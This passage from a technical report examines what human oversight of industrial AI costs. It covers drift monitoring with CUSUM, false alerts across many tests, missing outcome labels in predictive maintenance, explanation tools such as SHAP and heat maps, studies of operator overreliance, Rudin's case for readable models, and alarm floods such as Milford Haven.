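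Sculley and colleagues argue from experience with Google's software rather than from measurements, and they acknowledge that technical debt has no strict metric. A plant that already reviews every equipment change has an advantage over a software company, because it can add "Which models read this sensor?" to its review form. But the paper's strongest recommendation is comprehensive live monitoring, and monitors are also software, with their own inputs, settings and undeclared consumers.

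### What working teams have found since

Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, surveyed 91 people in 11 countries who work on machine-learning systems. Of these, 77 per cent monitored their systems in operation. Finding and fixing a problem took less than a day for 16 per cent of respondents, one or two days for 44 per cent, and three days or more for most of the rest. These figures are elapsed time, not hours worked, so they don't give the labour cost. A two-day delay would be acceptable for a model that warns of generator failures a month ahead, but if an AI controls a valve, the plant needs a fallback controller it can run on for days.

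About a third of the survey's respondents described what made monitoring hard. Of their answers, 40 per cent concerned ongoing work and expense, including false alarms, storage and the time needed to learn and modify the tools. Another 31 per cent concerned the initial set-up, such as choosing alert thresholds. Only 14 per cent of the respondents had worked in engineering, so the survey is weak evidence about industrial plants.

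Much of this work is easy to overlook in a pilot project. In *It Comes in Notebooks*, Shome, Cruz and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 practitioners about moving models into automated operation from computational notebooks, where a developer sees the result of each step. The developer had been checking the data and results by eye. Once the model ran unattended, the team had to replace that attention with data checks, logs, alerts on predictions and an audit trail. Shome and colleagues call the postponed work "oversight debt". Their interviewees came mostly from technology, healthcare, finance and universities, but the work is probably easy to miss in a predictive-maintenance pilot too, because the engineer who built the model also monitors it.

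There is little evidence that monitoring tools work in operation. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources, 78 of which presented a monitoring method or tool. Only nine of those 78 evaluated it in live production, and 45 gave no formal evaluation. The review found that software mostly handles detection and notification, while people still do much of the configuration, investigation and response. The most commonly reported difficulty was tracing a problem to the component that caused it (31 sources), followed by unclear responsibilities and missing skills (30). The review lists financial, computing, storage and human-attention costs, but gives no hours or sums for them.

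### Detecting drift with a running total

Drift is a change in the data or the plant that makes a trained model less accurate. The three-standard-deviation limits that CISA and its partners propose judge each reading separately, so they are slow to notice a small but lasting change. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up small deviations instead. At each check, the software calculates a running total:

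S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − m − k)

The software keeps a running total, S. For each new reading, x(t), it adds the difference between the reading and its normal average, m, then subtracts an allowance, k. While the plant is healthy, the allowance keeps pulling the total back to zero. If the average rises by more than k and stays there, the total climbs, and the software raises an alert when S exceeds a threshold, h. A second total, with the difference reversed, detects falls.

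For the pump, let x be the gap between the real and predicted bearing temperature. In normal operation it averages zero, with a standard deviation of 2°C. The engineer sets k at 1°C and h at 10°C. The bearing begins to wear, and the gaps on eight successive days are 3, 1, 4, 2, 0, 3, 2 and 4°C. The running total goes 2, 2, 5, 6, 5, 7, 8, 11, and the software raises an alert on the eighth day, when the total passes h. The largest single gap is 4°C, well below the 6°C limit.

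Engineers generally set the allowance, k, to half the shift they want to detect quickly, according to the textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains that a chart with this setting detects a shift of that size faster than any other chart with the same false-alert rate. A smaller k makes the chart better at detecting small shifts but slower to react to large ones. A drift smaller than k may go unnoticed for a very long time, because the allowance outweighs the drift at each check.

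The threshold h sets how much evidence must build up before the software raises an alert. SigmaXL, a vendor of statistical software, gives figures for the pump's settings, a k of half a standard deviation and an h of five. When the software watches for both rises and falls, it raises a false alert every 465 checks on average and finds a shift of one standard deviation in about 10. Using limits of three standard deviations on single readings gives false alerts slightly more often and takes around 44 checks to find the same shift.

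Raising h makes false alerts much rarer and adds only a modest delay. *Drift-Resilient Predictive Interference Management* (2026), which applies drift detection to radio networks, cites the mathematical result that the time between false alerts grows exponentially with h, while the delay grows only linearly. At the pump's settings, adding one standard deviation to h makes false alerts about 2.7 times rarer and adds roughly two checks to the delay. That extra delay is trivial if the software checks every minute, but it is about two months if x comes from a monthly oil analysis.

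Published average detection delays can make a strict alarm threshold look better than it is. *KAISEN* (2026) compared thresholds of four, six and eight standard deviations on models that predict patients' risks. No threshold caught the drift in every run, and the average delay leaves out the runs where the monitor missed it, so a strict threshold's misses don't raise its average. *KAISEN* also warns against aiming for zero false alarms, since a degraded model stays in use until the monitor has enough data to trigger an alarm.

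These calculations also assume that each reading is independent of the one before. Temperatures taken a minute apart are nearly identical, so one warm afternoon can push the total past h. Engineers therefore have to average the readings over longer periods or remove the predictable part first.

After a plant introduces a new sensor, product or model, someone has to estimate m again from a period when the plant was known to be healthy. With 16 daily readings, the estimate for the pump would typically be wrong by about 0.5°C, which is half of k. An estimate that is 0.5°C too low makes false alerts for rising temperature roughly six times as frequent. A plant that replaces sensors often may therefore be unable to fully trust its monitors for weeks of every year.

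### 2,400 tests a day

A false-alert rate that is tolerable for one test can be unworkable for a whole plant. Suppose a company has 40 models with 30 inputs each, and tests every input daily for a change in the average and a change in the spread. That makes 2,400 tests a day. If each test has a 1 per cent false-alert rate, the company gets an average of 24 false alerts a day when nothing is wrong. Related inputs tend to set off alerts together, so some days will have few false alerts and others many more than 24.

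The usual correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable false-alert rate by the number of tests. If the company will accept one false alert every ten days, each test may give only one false alert in 24,000 runs. The table shows how this affects the detection of a sensor that suddenly drifts by two standard deviations, assuming independent daily readings that follow a bell curve.

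| Test on each input | False alerts across the plant | Average time to find the drift |
|---|---|---|
| Single readings, limit at 2.6 standard deviations | 24 a day | 3 to 4 days |
| Single readings, limit at 4.1 standard deviations | 1 in 10 days | 56 days |
| CUSUM tuned to this drift | 1 in 10 days | 5 days |

The stricter limit is slow to detect drift because the drifted readings usually still fall inside it, and only an unusually high one crosses it. CUSUM avoids most of the delay by combining evidence from several days. It works less well if the real drift is much smaller than the drift the engineer tuned it to detect.

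The choice of test also matters, because some tests raise false alarms when batches are small. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring on census records, with no real change in the data. One common measure, the population stability index, sorts records into ten bins and compares the share in each bin with the share in past data. It raised an alert on all 30 days when each day's batch had 50 records, on about 12 days with 150 records, and on fewer than two with 200. With 50 records, chance alone produces an average index of about 0.18, close to the usual alert threshold of 0.2. A vibration sensor easily supplies 200 readings, but a laboratory that tests nine samples a day would need about three weeks to collect that many.

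A test can raise few false alerts and still be poor at detecting drift. In Singh's experiment, another detector raised almost no alerts when nothing had changed, but it also missed almost all of the drift that Singh then introduced. Singh reports that the Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alerts, but the experiment does not support this, because the detailed results show the same counts with and without the correction.

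Even a correct drift alert may not call for any action. For example, cooling water gets warmer every summer, and a model trained on several years of data should cope. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) point out that only some shifts make a model worse, and propose a monitor that identifies those shifts using disagreement between predictive models. The company could also run fewer tests by checking the 40 models' outputs instead of their 1,200 inputs. That would cut the number of tests to 80 and the false alerts to fewer than one a day, at the 1 per cent rate. But the company would then miss a failing sensor until it had affected a prediction.

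### Advice that removes its own evidence

The most direct way to monitor a model is to compare its predictions with what happened. In predictive maintenance, this often becomes impossible as soon as someone follows the advice. If a model predicts that a bearing will fail within a month and a technician replaces it the next day, nobody will learn whether it would have failed. Saxena, Celaya and colleagues call this the paradox of prognostics in their 2010 NASA paper, *Metrics for Offline Evaluation of Prognostic Performance*. Airlines, for example, rarely let an engine fault develop into a failure, and letting engines fail to test the predictions would be too dangerous and expensive.

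The problem is an example of selective labels, where an outcome is visible only for cases that an earlier decision selected. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes it in medicine, where doctors confirm a diagnosis only in the patients they choose to test. In a plant, engineers see the outcomes of the advice they ignored, which is probably the advice that looked least convincing.

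Missing outcomes can also spoil the next version of the model. Suppose 20 bearings vibrate severely, 18 would have failed, and the company replaces all 20. The records now show 20 cases of severe vibration and no failures. A model retrained on these records would learn that severe vibration is harmless. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) analyses this problem, which arises because a model fitted to new outcomes also learns the effect of the old model's advice.

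Throwing out the incomplete cases causes the opposite error. Suppose three of a company's ten machines fail, at 4, 7 and 10 months, and the company replaces the other seven at 12 months. The failed machines lasted 7 months on average, but the other seven all lasted at least 12. *Data Driven Block Replacement Scheduling* (2026) notes that a schedule based only on completed lifetimes can lead a company to replace machines too often. It uses a standard method from survival analysis, the Kaplan-Meier estimator, which counts the seven machines as having lasted at least 12 months. This corrects the estimate when the company replaces machines on a fixed date. It works less well when the company replaces the machines that look worst, because the machines still in use are then no longer typical.

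Even when a machine does fail, it takes work to establish what happened. *Long Horizon Transformer Quantile Fault Prediction for Multi Site Industrial Predictive Maintenance* (2026) used operator logs, maintenance records and fault codes from the controllers. It counted an event as a failure only if at least two of the three agreed, and experts reviewed the unclear cases. *Predictive maintenance solution for industrial systems* (2024) calls such labelling a complex process that has to run continuously, and recommends methods that learn without labels. But a company using those methods still needs to know what happened to the machines to check whether the warnings were right.

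Roychoudhury, Sheth and Wassar (2026), who work for the oilfield services company SLB, offer a partial solution in *Evaluation of Remaining Useful Life Prediction Algorithms*. Their software treats today's condition, such as the current pressure drop across a filter, as if it were the failure point and checks whether earlier predictions got the timing right. It also checks whether the model had forecast today's sensor reading accurately.

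The two checks sometimes disagreed sharply in tests on a filter, an electrical bushing, an oil heater and a gas-separation membrane. In one snapshot of the bushing, all the earlier forecasts of its electrical conductance were within 20 per cent of the real value, but the predictions of remaining life scored only 0.14 out of 1, even with a tolerance of 40 per cent. Maintenance planners use the remaining-life predictions, and a dashboard that showed only the sensor forecasts would not have shown them that these were mostly wrong.

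The method assumes steady wear in one direction. Roychoudhury and colleagues acknowledge that a model could pass and still fail near the end of a machine's life if wear suddenly speeds up, and that repairs break the comparison. To get better evidence, a company can have technicians take apart the components they remove and record the damage, which takes workshop time. It can also let cheap parts run to failure where that would do no harm. This might cost a few hundred pounds for a fan with a spare beside it, but for a turbine, inspection is probably the only sensible choice.

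### Revalidation, logs and second models

After each update, engineers have to test the new model against past faults, reset its alert thresholds and usually run it beside the old version for a while. Sculley and colleagues warned that setting thresholds by hand across many models is slow and error-prone, and suggested that software could learn them from data held back from training. Someone would still have to confirm that those data reflect current conditions at the plant.

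If the company with 40 models retrains each one four times a year, and each revalidation takes two working days, the total is 320 working days a year, or about one and a half full-time engineers. The two days are an assumption, and a company's own timesheets would give a better figure. The calculation shows why retraining every model on a fixed schedule can cost more than retraining only those that have become less accurate.

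A plant may have too few past faults to show that a new version is reliable. If the new version catches all of the last 12 faults, its true miss rate could still be as high as 22 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Showing that it misses fewer than 1 per cent would take about 300 faults without a miss, which is 25 years of data for a plant with 12 relevant faults a year. Data that old would come from different sensors and probably different machines. Engineers can add simulated faults, but they then have to validate the simulator.

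Storing the logs may cost very little or a great deal, depending on the kind of data the AI uses. If the company records all 1,200 inputs every second, using 16 bytes for each value and its timestamp, it collects about 1.7 gigabytes a day. A year of this fits on one ordinary disk. An inspection camera that takes ten 2-megabyte pictures a second produces the same amount in less than 90 seconds, and about 630 terabytes in a year of continuous running. Keeping only the pictures of rejected parts would save space, but nobody could later count the faulty parts that the AI passed. Also keeping a random 1 per cent of the other pictures would preserve some of that evidence and add about 6 terabytes a year.

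The logs are also of limited use without a record of the model version, thresholds and sensor calibrations in effect at the time. These records take up almost no space, but staff have to keep them accurate for years.

When one model checks another, the extra computing depends on the checker's size and how often it runs. A checker as large as the original roughly doubles the computing if it examines every output. This hardly matters for a small model that reads a few dozen sensors, but for a large vision model it could mean buying a second set of processors. On a line that inspects ten parts a second, both models together have to keep up with that rate.

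Naveed and colleagues' 2026 review found that developers reduce this cost by using smaller checking models and by checking only a sample of outputs. Checking a random 5 per cent adds only about 5 per cent to the computing if the checking model is the same size as the model it checks. This can be enough to reveal a gradual loss of accuracy, but it leaves 95 per cent of isolated errors unchecked. If an AI controls equipment, the checks that block dangerous actions therefore have to run on every action, and a company can save money by using sampling only for the checks that look for a gradual loss of accuracy.

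## What do explanations cost, and do they help?

When a model recommends a repair or rejects a part, someone may have to decide whether to trust its output. Explanation tools show that person something about how the model produced it. CISA and its partners left open whether such tools would be adequate for operational technology (OT), and experiments with users give mixed results.

An operator may see any of four kinds of explanation. A maintenance screen can list the sensor readings that most raised or lowered a prediction. A heat map can colour the areas of an inspection image that influenced the result. A warning about a gearbox can come with the most similar past vibration records and what technicians found when they opened those machines. A language model can write out reasons in sentences.

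Ranked inputs and heat maps describe the model rather than the equipment. If vibration ranks first, it raised the prediction the most, but the pump may be vibrating because of a loose mounting bolt, or the sensor may be faulty. Past cases are closer to evidence about the machine, as long as someone recorded what the technicians found.

### Dividing a prediction among three sensors

SHAP is a common method for ranking a model's inputs. It uses Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a fair way to divide a group's earnings among its members. For a maintenance model, SHAP takes the difference between the prediction for a given machine and the prediction for a typical one, and divides it among the model's inputs.

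Suppose a model estimates a pump's chance of failing this month from its vibration, temperature and pressure. The estimate is 10 per cent with typical readings and 70 per cent with this pump's readings. To divide the difference of 60 percentage points among the three readings, the software runs the model with every combination of actual and typical values.

| Actual readings used | Predicted chance of failure |
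|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Vibration | 30% |
| Temperature | 20% |
| Pressure | 10% |
| Vibration and temperature | 60% |
| Vibration and pressure | 40% |
| Temperature and pressure | 20% |
| All three | 70% |

How much vibration contributes depends on when the software adds it. If it comes first, the prediction rises from 10 to 30 per cent, which is 20 points. If it comes last, the rise is from 20 to 70, or 50 points. The Shapley value is the average over every possible order. Three sensors have six orders, in which vibration adds 20, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 50 points, so its value is 35. Temperature gets 20 and pressure 5, and the three values add up to 60. The general formula for input i, out of n inputs, is:

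φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here S is a set of inputs other than i, |S| is its size, and v(S) is the prediction when only the inputs in S have their actual readings. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the inputs in S come before i, and the sum runs over every possible S.

A list that reads 35, 20 and 5 doesn't show an engineer that the model treats the combination of vibration and temperature as dangerous. Vibration alone adds 20 points and temperature alone adds 10, but together they add 50. *Neuro-symbolic AI for Predictive Maintenance (PdM)* (2026), a review, also warns that SHAP's additive contributions can oversimplify complex dependencies, and that the results are hard to interpret when there are many inputs and time steps.

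Exact calculation also becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. Each input can have its actual or its typical reading, so n inputs have 2ⁿ combinations. Three sensors have 8 combinations, and 20 have 1,048,576. If the model takes a millisecond per run, explaining one prediction takes about 17 minutes with 20 inputs and 12 days with 30. In practice it takes longer, because the software usually runs each combination many times, using readings from past records in place of the typical ones, and averages the results.

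The usual shortcut is to try a random sample of orders, which gives estimated values. With 100 orders, the software needs only about 2,000 runs for 20 inputs. Vibration's 35 points would typically be wrong by a little over one point, and halving that error would take four times as many runs. Two sensors with similar values might swap places in the ranking if the software repeated the calculation. For models made of decision trees, a method called TreeExplainer uses the trees' branches to avoid trying every combination, but it does not work on neural networks.

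Many shortcuts also mix readings as if the sensors were independent, so the software may combine the temperature of an overheating pump with the motor current of an idle one. The model was not trained on such cases, so its outputs for them mean little, but they still count towards the average. *Multi-Agent System-driven Digital Twins for predictive maintenance* (2026) describes SHAP as hard to run in real time on small embedded computers, and says researchers still have to test the faster methods' accuracy and their effect on operators' confidence.

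Even an exact Shapley value does not show whether the prediction is right. *An Empirical Study on Predictive Maintenance for Component X* (2026) uses SHAP to explain fault predictions for Scania trucks. In testing, the model wrongly put 2,928 of the 4,903 trucks in the healthiest class into the most urgent one. SHAP can list reasons for each of those false alerts as easily as for a real fault.

### The other costs

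Designing the screen that human overseers use takes expert time. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked experts in psychology and computer science to oversee an AI that graded student tests, then to design a better interface for the job. The participants wanted, among other things, more insight into what the AI could do and how it reached its decisions. They worked in four groups of three, and each person spent four hours on the exercise. A company doing the same would need 48 hours of expert time to produce paper mock-ups, before writing any software.

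Engineers also have to check that the explanations reflect the model. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, examined heat maps for four neural networks that classify defects on semiconductor wafers. For one network, the raw heat maps had nearly the same bright patch in the upper left of every wafer. For another network, which was equally accurate, the patch was usually in a lower corner. Neither set of maps was measurably related to where the defects were, so an inspector who followed them would have searched the wrong part of the wafer.

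The main test in the audit was to blank out the pixels that a heat map ranked highest. If the map is faithful, the network's confidence should fall quickly. Jia and colleagues also tried a slower kind of heat map, made by hiding random parts of the image 4,000 times and recording how the output changes. On the wafers, these maps were more faithful than the standard ones for all four networks. At 5 milliseconds per run, each map takes 20 seconds. That is far too slow for a production line but fine for an occasional audit, since engineers could check 200 images in a little over an hour.

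The results do not carry over from one test or product to another. When Jia and colleagues blurred the pixels instead of blanking them, the network whose standard maps had looked most faithful ranked near the bottom. On photographs of manufactured goods, the slow method did worse than the standard maps for three of the four networks. A company therefore needs to choose a test that suits its own images, and probably to repeat it whenever it retrains the model.

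Operators need time to learn what the explanations mean. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), one participant reported feeling a little more confident by the third attempt, and another said that the AI's advice had made no sense at first. Operators also need time to read each explanation. If a plant's operators handle 300 alerts a day and each explanation takes an extra 20 seconds, reading them takes 100 minutes a day, or about 600 hours a year. Heat maps may add much less time, as an experiment at Siemens found.

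### The Siemens experiment

The strongest industrial evidence that explanations help comes from a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, asked workers there to inspect 200 pictures of circuit boards within 35 minutes and approve or reject each one. The 48 workers in the final sample had nearly 14 years' experience on average. All of them saw an AI's quality score from 0 to 100 and a picture of a faultless board for comparison. Some, chosen at random, also saw a heat map of suspected defects.

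| | Score only | Score and heat map | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Defective boards rejected | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Correct AI outputs followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | – |
| Wrong AI outputs overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | – |
| Seconds per board | 5.01 | 4.88 | – |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of good boards approved and the share of defective boards rejected. The heat map raised the workers' balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 3 to 12. The small difference in their speed could easily be due to chance.

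Workers who saw only the score did worse than the AI alone. Of the 28 defective boards, the AI caught 26 and these workers caught about 23 on average. Workers with the heat map also caught about 26. Much of the explanation's benefit therefore came from stopping people from overruling the AI when it was right.

The AI's accuracy implies that it was wrong on only five of the 200 boards, so the rise from 86.4 to 96.9 per cent for wrong AI outputs amounts to about half a board per worker. The share of defective boards, 14 per cent, was also higher than these workers would normally see. The experiment measured how well people sorted pictures of circuit boards, not plant safety. To estimate any gain in safety, a company would also need to know how often a missed defect leads to an accident.

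### When explanations make people agree too much

Senoner and colleagues ran a second experiment, in which 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. The heat map again raised balanced accuracy, from 79.1 to 83.8 per cent. It also raised the share of correct AI outputs that the radiologists followed, from 72.4 to 82.1 per cent. But the share of wrong outputs that they overruled fell from 57.7 to 50.8 per cent. The heat map seems to have made them agree with the AI more often, whether or not the AI was right.

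*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found the same pattern in an experiment where the AI's advice was right three-quarters of the time. With the most detailed advice and explanations, people followed correct advice in 77.4 per cent of cases, up from 67.8 per cent with plain advice, but overrode wrong advice in 35.4 per cent, down from 43.8 per cent. They were no better at telling good advice from bad, and made better use of the advice overall only because most of it was correct.

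Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is right and what its errors cost. Suppose a maintenance model is right 99 per cent of the time and explanations have the same effect on technicians. In 10,000 recommendations, the technicians would reject about 950 fewer correct ones and accept eight or nine more wrong ones. If wrongly rejecting a recommendation costs £200 on average, the explanations save £190,000 in wrongful rejections. But they lose money overall if each extra accepted error costs more than about £23,000, which a generator failure easily could.

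Heat maps can cause the same problem in factory inspection. In *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2024), participants checked moulds in a simulated chocolate factory. Heat maps made them faster, and helped when the AI had found the fault and highlighted it correctly. When the heat map highlighted an intact area and the fault was elsewhere, people did worse than without it. Eye tracking showed that they spent less time searching the rest of the mould. In *Can visual decisions be manipulated by explainable artificial intelligence?*, Müller later asked people whether to keep or discard faulty chocolate bars. Heat maps made them discard more bars with large, inconspicuous faults and fewer with small, obvious ones, but only if they did not look at the original picture.

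Explanations written by language models carry an extra risk, because the text can be fluent but wrong. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) found such errors by comparing a model's narratives with what had happened, but did not test whether they would mislead an operator. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people charts and heat maps with and without written explanations. On five-point scales, the text raised people's sense of understanding by 0.35 points and their trust by 0.26. With the text, they spent about 5 per cent longer on each page, a difference that could be due to chance.

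One of the seven examples was a Siemens circuit board, and its written explanation ended by citing the accuracy gains from the Zug experiment. The prompt had asked the language model to include such figures. Some of the extra trust may therefore have come from what was effectively an advertisement. Truss and colleagues did not measure whether people trusted the right predictions, which is what matters for oversight.

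Heat maps helped the Siemens workers catch errors but didn't help the radiologists, possibly because the workers could check the advice more easily. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites research which found that explanations prevent blind acceptance only if they make checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. The Siemens heat map marked places where a board differed from a faultless one, and the worker could check these against a picture of a faultless board in a few seconds. A radiologist shown a highlighted patch on a chest X-ray still has to make a hard judgement. This account fits the results, but nobody has tested it by varying how easy the check is on a real production line.

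Designers can try to make an AI's answers easier to check. In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, people reading chest X-rays looked back and forth between the AI's output and the image more often when the AI was wrong, and explanations designed for checking strengthened this effect. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) compared giving people arguments for an AI's answer with giving them arguments both for and against it. When people saw only arguments for the answer, 43.9 per cent of the answers they accepted were wrong, compared with 40.9 per cent when they saw both sides. The improvement is small, and with 25 people in each group, the evidence for it is weak.

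Getting operators to agree with the AI more often can also be useful. Operators in biopharmaceutical plants sometimes switch off advanced controllers they do not understand, according to *Digital Twins in Biopharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2025). The operators in Yokkaichi who rang a colleague to ask whether to stop the AI were in a similar position. If the AI is usually right and a separate monitor blocks dangerous actions, an explanation that persuades operators to leave the AI running saves money at little risk. Without the monitor, the same explanation could persuade them to leave the AI running during a fault.

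### Rudin's alternative

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that companies should avoid the problem by using models simple enough to read. A readable model for the pump might give two points for high vibration, two for a bearing more than 6°C hotter than expected and one for more than 8,000 hours since the last overhaul, and recommend an inspection when the total reaches three. An operator can check the sum by hand and, if a technician replaced the thermometer yesterday, can see that the two temperature points may be wrong.

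Rudin objects to explaining complex models mainly because an explanation cannot be completely faithful to the model. If it were, it would be equivalent to the model, and the company could use it instead. An explanation that matches the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong in the other tenth of cases, and the operator does not know which. Even a correct explanation may leave out too much. Rudin shows an image classifier whose heat maps for "Siberian husky" and "flute" look essentially the same on a picture of a dog, so they show which parts of the image the network used but not how it used them. Engineers also have to troubleshoot both the original model and the explanation model when something goes wrong.

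She also argues that readable models need not be less accurate, contrary to common belief. Where the data consist of meaningful measurements, she says, simple and complex models often perform about equally well. Her industrial example is a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, using records going back to the 1890s. The algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent on the same data. The team gained more from being able to interpret the results, which helped them find errors in the data and correct false assumptions. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) says that most people never try to build a readable model.

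The usual objection is that readable models are less accurate on some tasks. Image inspection is the clearest case, because a single pixel means nothing by itself and nobody can write a short points system for a scratch that may appear anywhere, at any angle. Rudin accepts that deep learning brings major gains in computer vision and that readability is harder to define there, but she argues that designers can build some forms of readability into the networks without losing accuracy.

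Evidence from industrial images is still thin. In the wafer audit, the network whose standard heat maps looked most faithful had a balanced accuracy of 79.9 per cent, compared with 90.1 per cent for the two best classifiers. This does not cleanly test Rudin's claim, because that network was not readable in her sense, and Jia and colleagues attribute its lower accuracy to a design that needs more training data. *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) proposes a compromise, a detector that bases its decision on concepts people can name. In an online study with 32 people, participants found its explanation helpful but were misled by it in 3.1 per cent of responses, the lowest share of the three systems compared. The participants were judging images from public collections, not working on a production line.

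Rudin's position is strongest for predictive maintenance with a few dozen meaningful sensor readings, especially if operators often know something the model does not, such as whether a pump was repaired that morning. A complex model with explanations makes more sense for images, sound and raw vibration signals, if operators can quickly check what the explanations highlight. When an AI changes settings every few minutes, nobody will have time to read the reasons for each action, so explanations mainly help the engineers who test and repair it. Those engineers can also use part of Rudin's approach by building known relationships into the model, for example that predicted risk must never fall as vibration rises. In the Trane buildings, Luo and colleagues had to test for such relationships after training.

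A company can test Rudin's claim on its own records by building a readable model first and comparing it with a complex one. Suppose the readable model catches 45 of the last 50 failures and the complex model catches 47, with equally few false alerts. A difference of two could easily be chance, and the readable model would save the company the cost of producing and auditing explanations. If the readable model caught only 30, the company would have good reason to use the complex model and pay for explanations.

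## How much attention does human review need, and what does it catch?

Monitors, drift tests and explanation tools all produce output for people to read, and people can read only so much of it in a day. Process plants ran into this limit with their alarm systems decades before they had AI, and their records show what happens when software produces more signals than operators can answer.

### Why plants have too many alarms

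Until the 1970s, operators watched panels of instruments in local control rooms. A new alarm took up panel space and engineering time, so somebody had to justify it. In modern control software an engineer can add one with a click, and ABB's 2021 slides, *Alarm Management*, describe alarms as effectively "free". Plants ended up with thousands of them. Offshore Engineer's *Cause for alarm* describes an offshore platform whose control system had more than 10,000 individual alarms, and overloaded operators who acknowledge alarms without looking at them.

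The operator has to notice each alarm, work out what it means and decide what to do, usually in the middle of another task. Most of that effort may be wasted. Stanton, in *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, cites a 1983 study by Kragt and Bonten in which only 7 per cent of alarms led an operator to act. One reason is that engineers choose alarm limits for normal running, so a start-up or shutdown can set off alarms when nothing is wrong. A reading that hovers around its limit can also trigger the same alarm repeatedly. Operators trust an alarm less each time it turns out to be false.

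*Reduction of Nuisance Alarms by Implementing the Alarm Management Lifecycle*, from the engineering consultancy E2G, describes how this distrust led to a boiler shutdown. A detector alarm indicated hydrocarbons in the condensate. The alarm was correct, and the operator had time to isolate the contaminated condensate and knew how. But the same detector had failed often and raised many false alarms, so the operator silenced it without acting on it. A few hours later, the oily condensate had mixed with the boiler's feedwater, and the boiler tripped.

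### Milford Haven

The best-known alarm flood happened at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. A morning thunderstorm started a fire and disrupted the plant. Operators shut down most of it but kept running the cracking unit, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products. A valve at the outlet of one of the unit's columns had stuck shut, although the control system showed it as open. Liquid kept entering the column and could leave only through the relief system, which carried it to the flare until a corroded pipe broke. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded roughly five hours after the storm. The explosion injured 26 people, and rebuilding cost around £48 million.

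The Health and Safety Executive, the UK's workplace safety regulator, investigated the explosion and found that there were too many alarms, that they were poorly prioritised, and that the screens gave no overview of the process. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, the two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every two to three seconds. If they had shared the alarms and spent only ten seconds on each, they would have needed 23 minutes. The operators needed to see that more liquid was entering the column than leaving it, but none of the alarms showed this clearly.

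In September 1998, explosions at an Australian gas plant killed two people, injured eight and cut Melbourne's gas supply for two weeks. According to HPOG, a group that works on human performance in the oil and gas industry, investigators found that operators routinely ignored alarms. They received 300 to 400 a day, and during one incident they received 8,500, about 12 a minute for nearly 12 hours. The alarm flood at Milford Haven came during an emergency, but the Australian operators had got used to ignoring alarms on ordinary days.

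### How many alarms an operator can handle

The usual benchmarks come from three documents: EEMUA 191, a guideline from an association of equipment users; ISA-18.2, an American standard; and IEC 62682, an international standard that differs only slightly from ISA-18.2. The table combines the limits given by ABB with those given by Emerson, another automation company. Emerson also lists the levels at which a plant should take action.

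| Measure, for one operator | Target | Take action |
|---|---|---|
| Average rate in normal operation | 1 to 2 in 10 minutes | More than 3 |
| Alarms in the first 10 minutes of an upset | Fewer than 10 | – |
| Share of 10-minute periods with more than 10 alarms | Under 1% | Over 5% |
| Share of all alarms that come from the 10 most frequent | Up to about 5% | Over 20% |
| Share of alarms with high priority | About 5% | Over 15% |
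| Alarms active for more than 24 hours | Fewer than 5 | More than 5 |

At one alarm every ten minutes, operators would get 144 a day. At Milford Haven, they got nearly twice that many in the last 11 minutes. IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example of a flood, and counts the flood as over only when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. The Australian plant's 300 to 400 alarms a day was only slightly above the upper end of the normal target, so an average within the target doesn't prove that operators are reading their alarms.

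AI monitoring can use up much of this allowance. The company in the earlier example, with 40 models and 2,400 drift tests a day, received 24 false alerts a day. If it sent them all to the control room, they would use up a sixth of one operator's daily allowance of 144 alarms. Most should not go there. According to HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?*, every alarm should have a defined response, and operators should have enough time to carry it out before the plant's condition gets worse. A warning that a generator may fail within 30 days needs no response from the control room tonight, so it belongs in the maintenance planner's queue. The planner can still receive too many warnings. Dadashi and Sharples, who studied alarms from railway condition-monitoring equipment, note that false alarms and floods of alarms can make it very hard to diagnose infrastructure faults and act on them.

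### The work of justifying each alarm

To reduce alarms to a manageable number, a plant has to rationalise them, a step that cheap software had allowed it to skip. A team of operators and engineers goes through the alarms, removes those that need no response, and records the cause, consequence and correct action for the rest. *How much time does alarm rationalization take?*, by exida, a consultancy that runs such projects, cites a common figure of 100 to 200 alarms per eight-hour day. If a team of five gets through 150 a day, each alarm takes 16 minutes of staff time.

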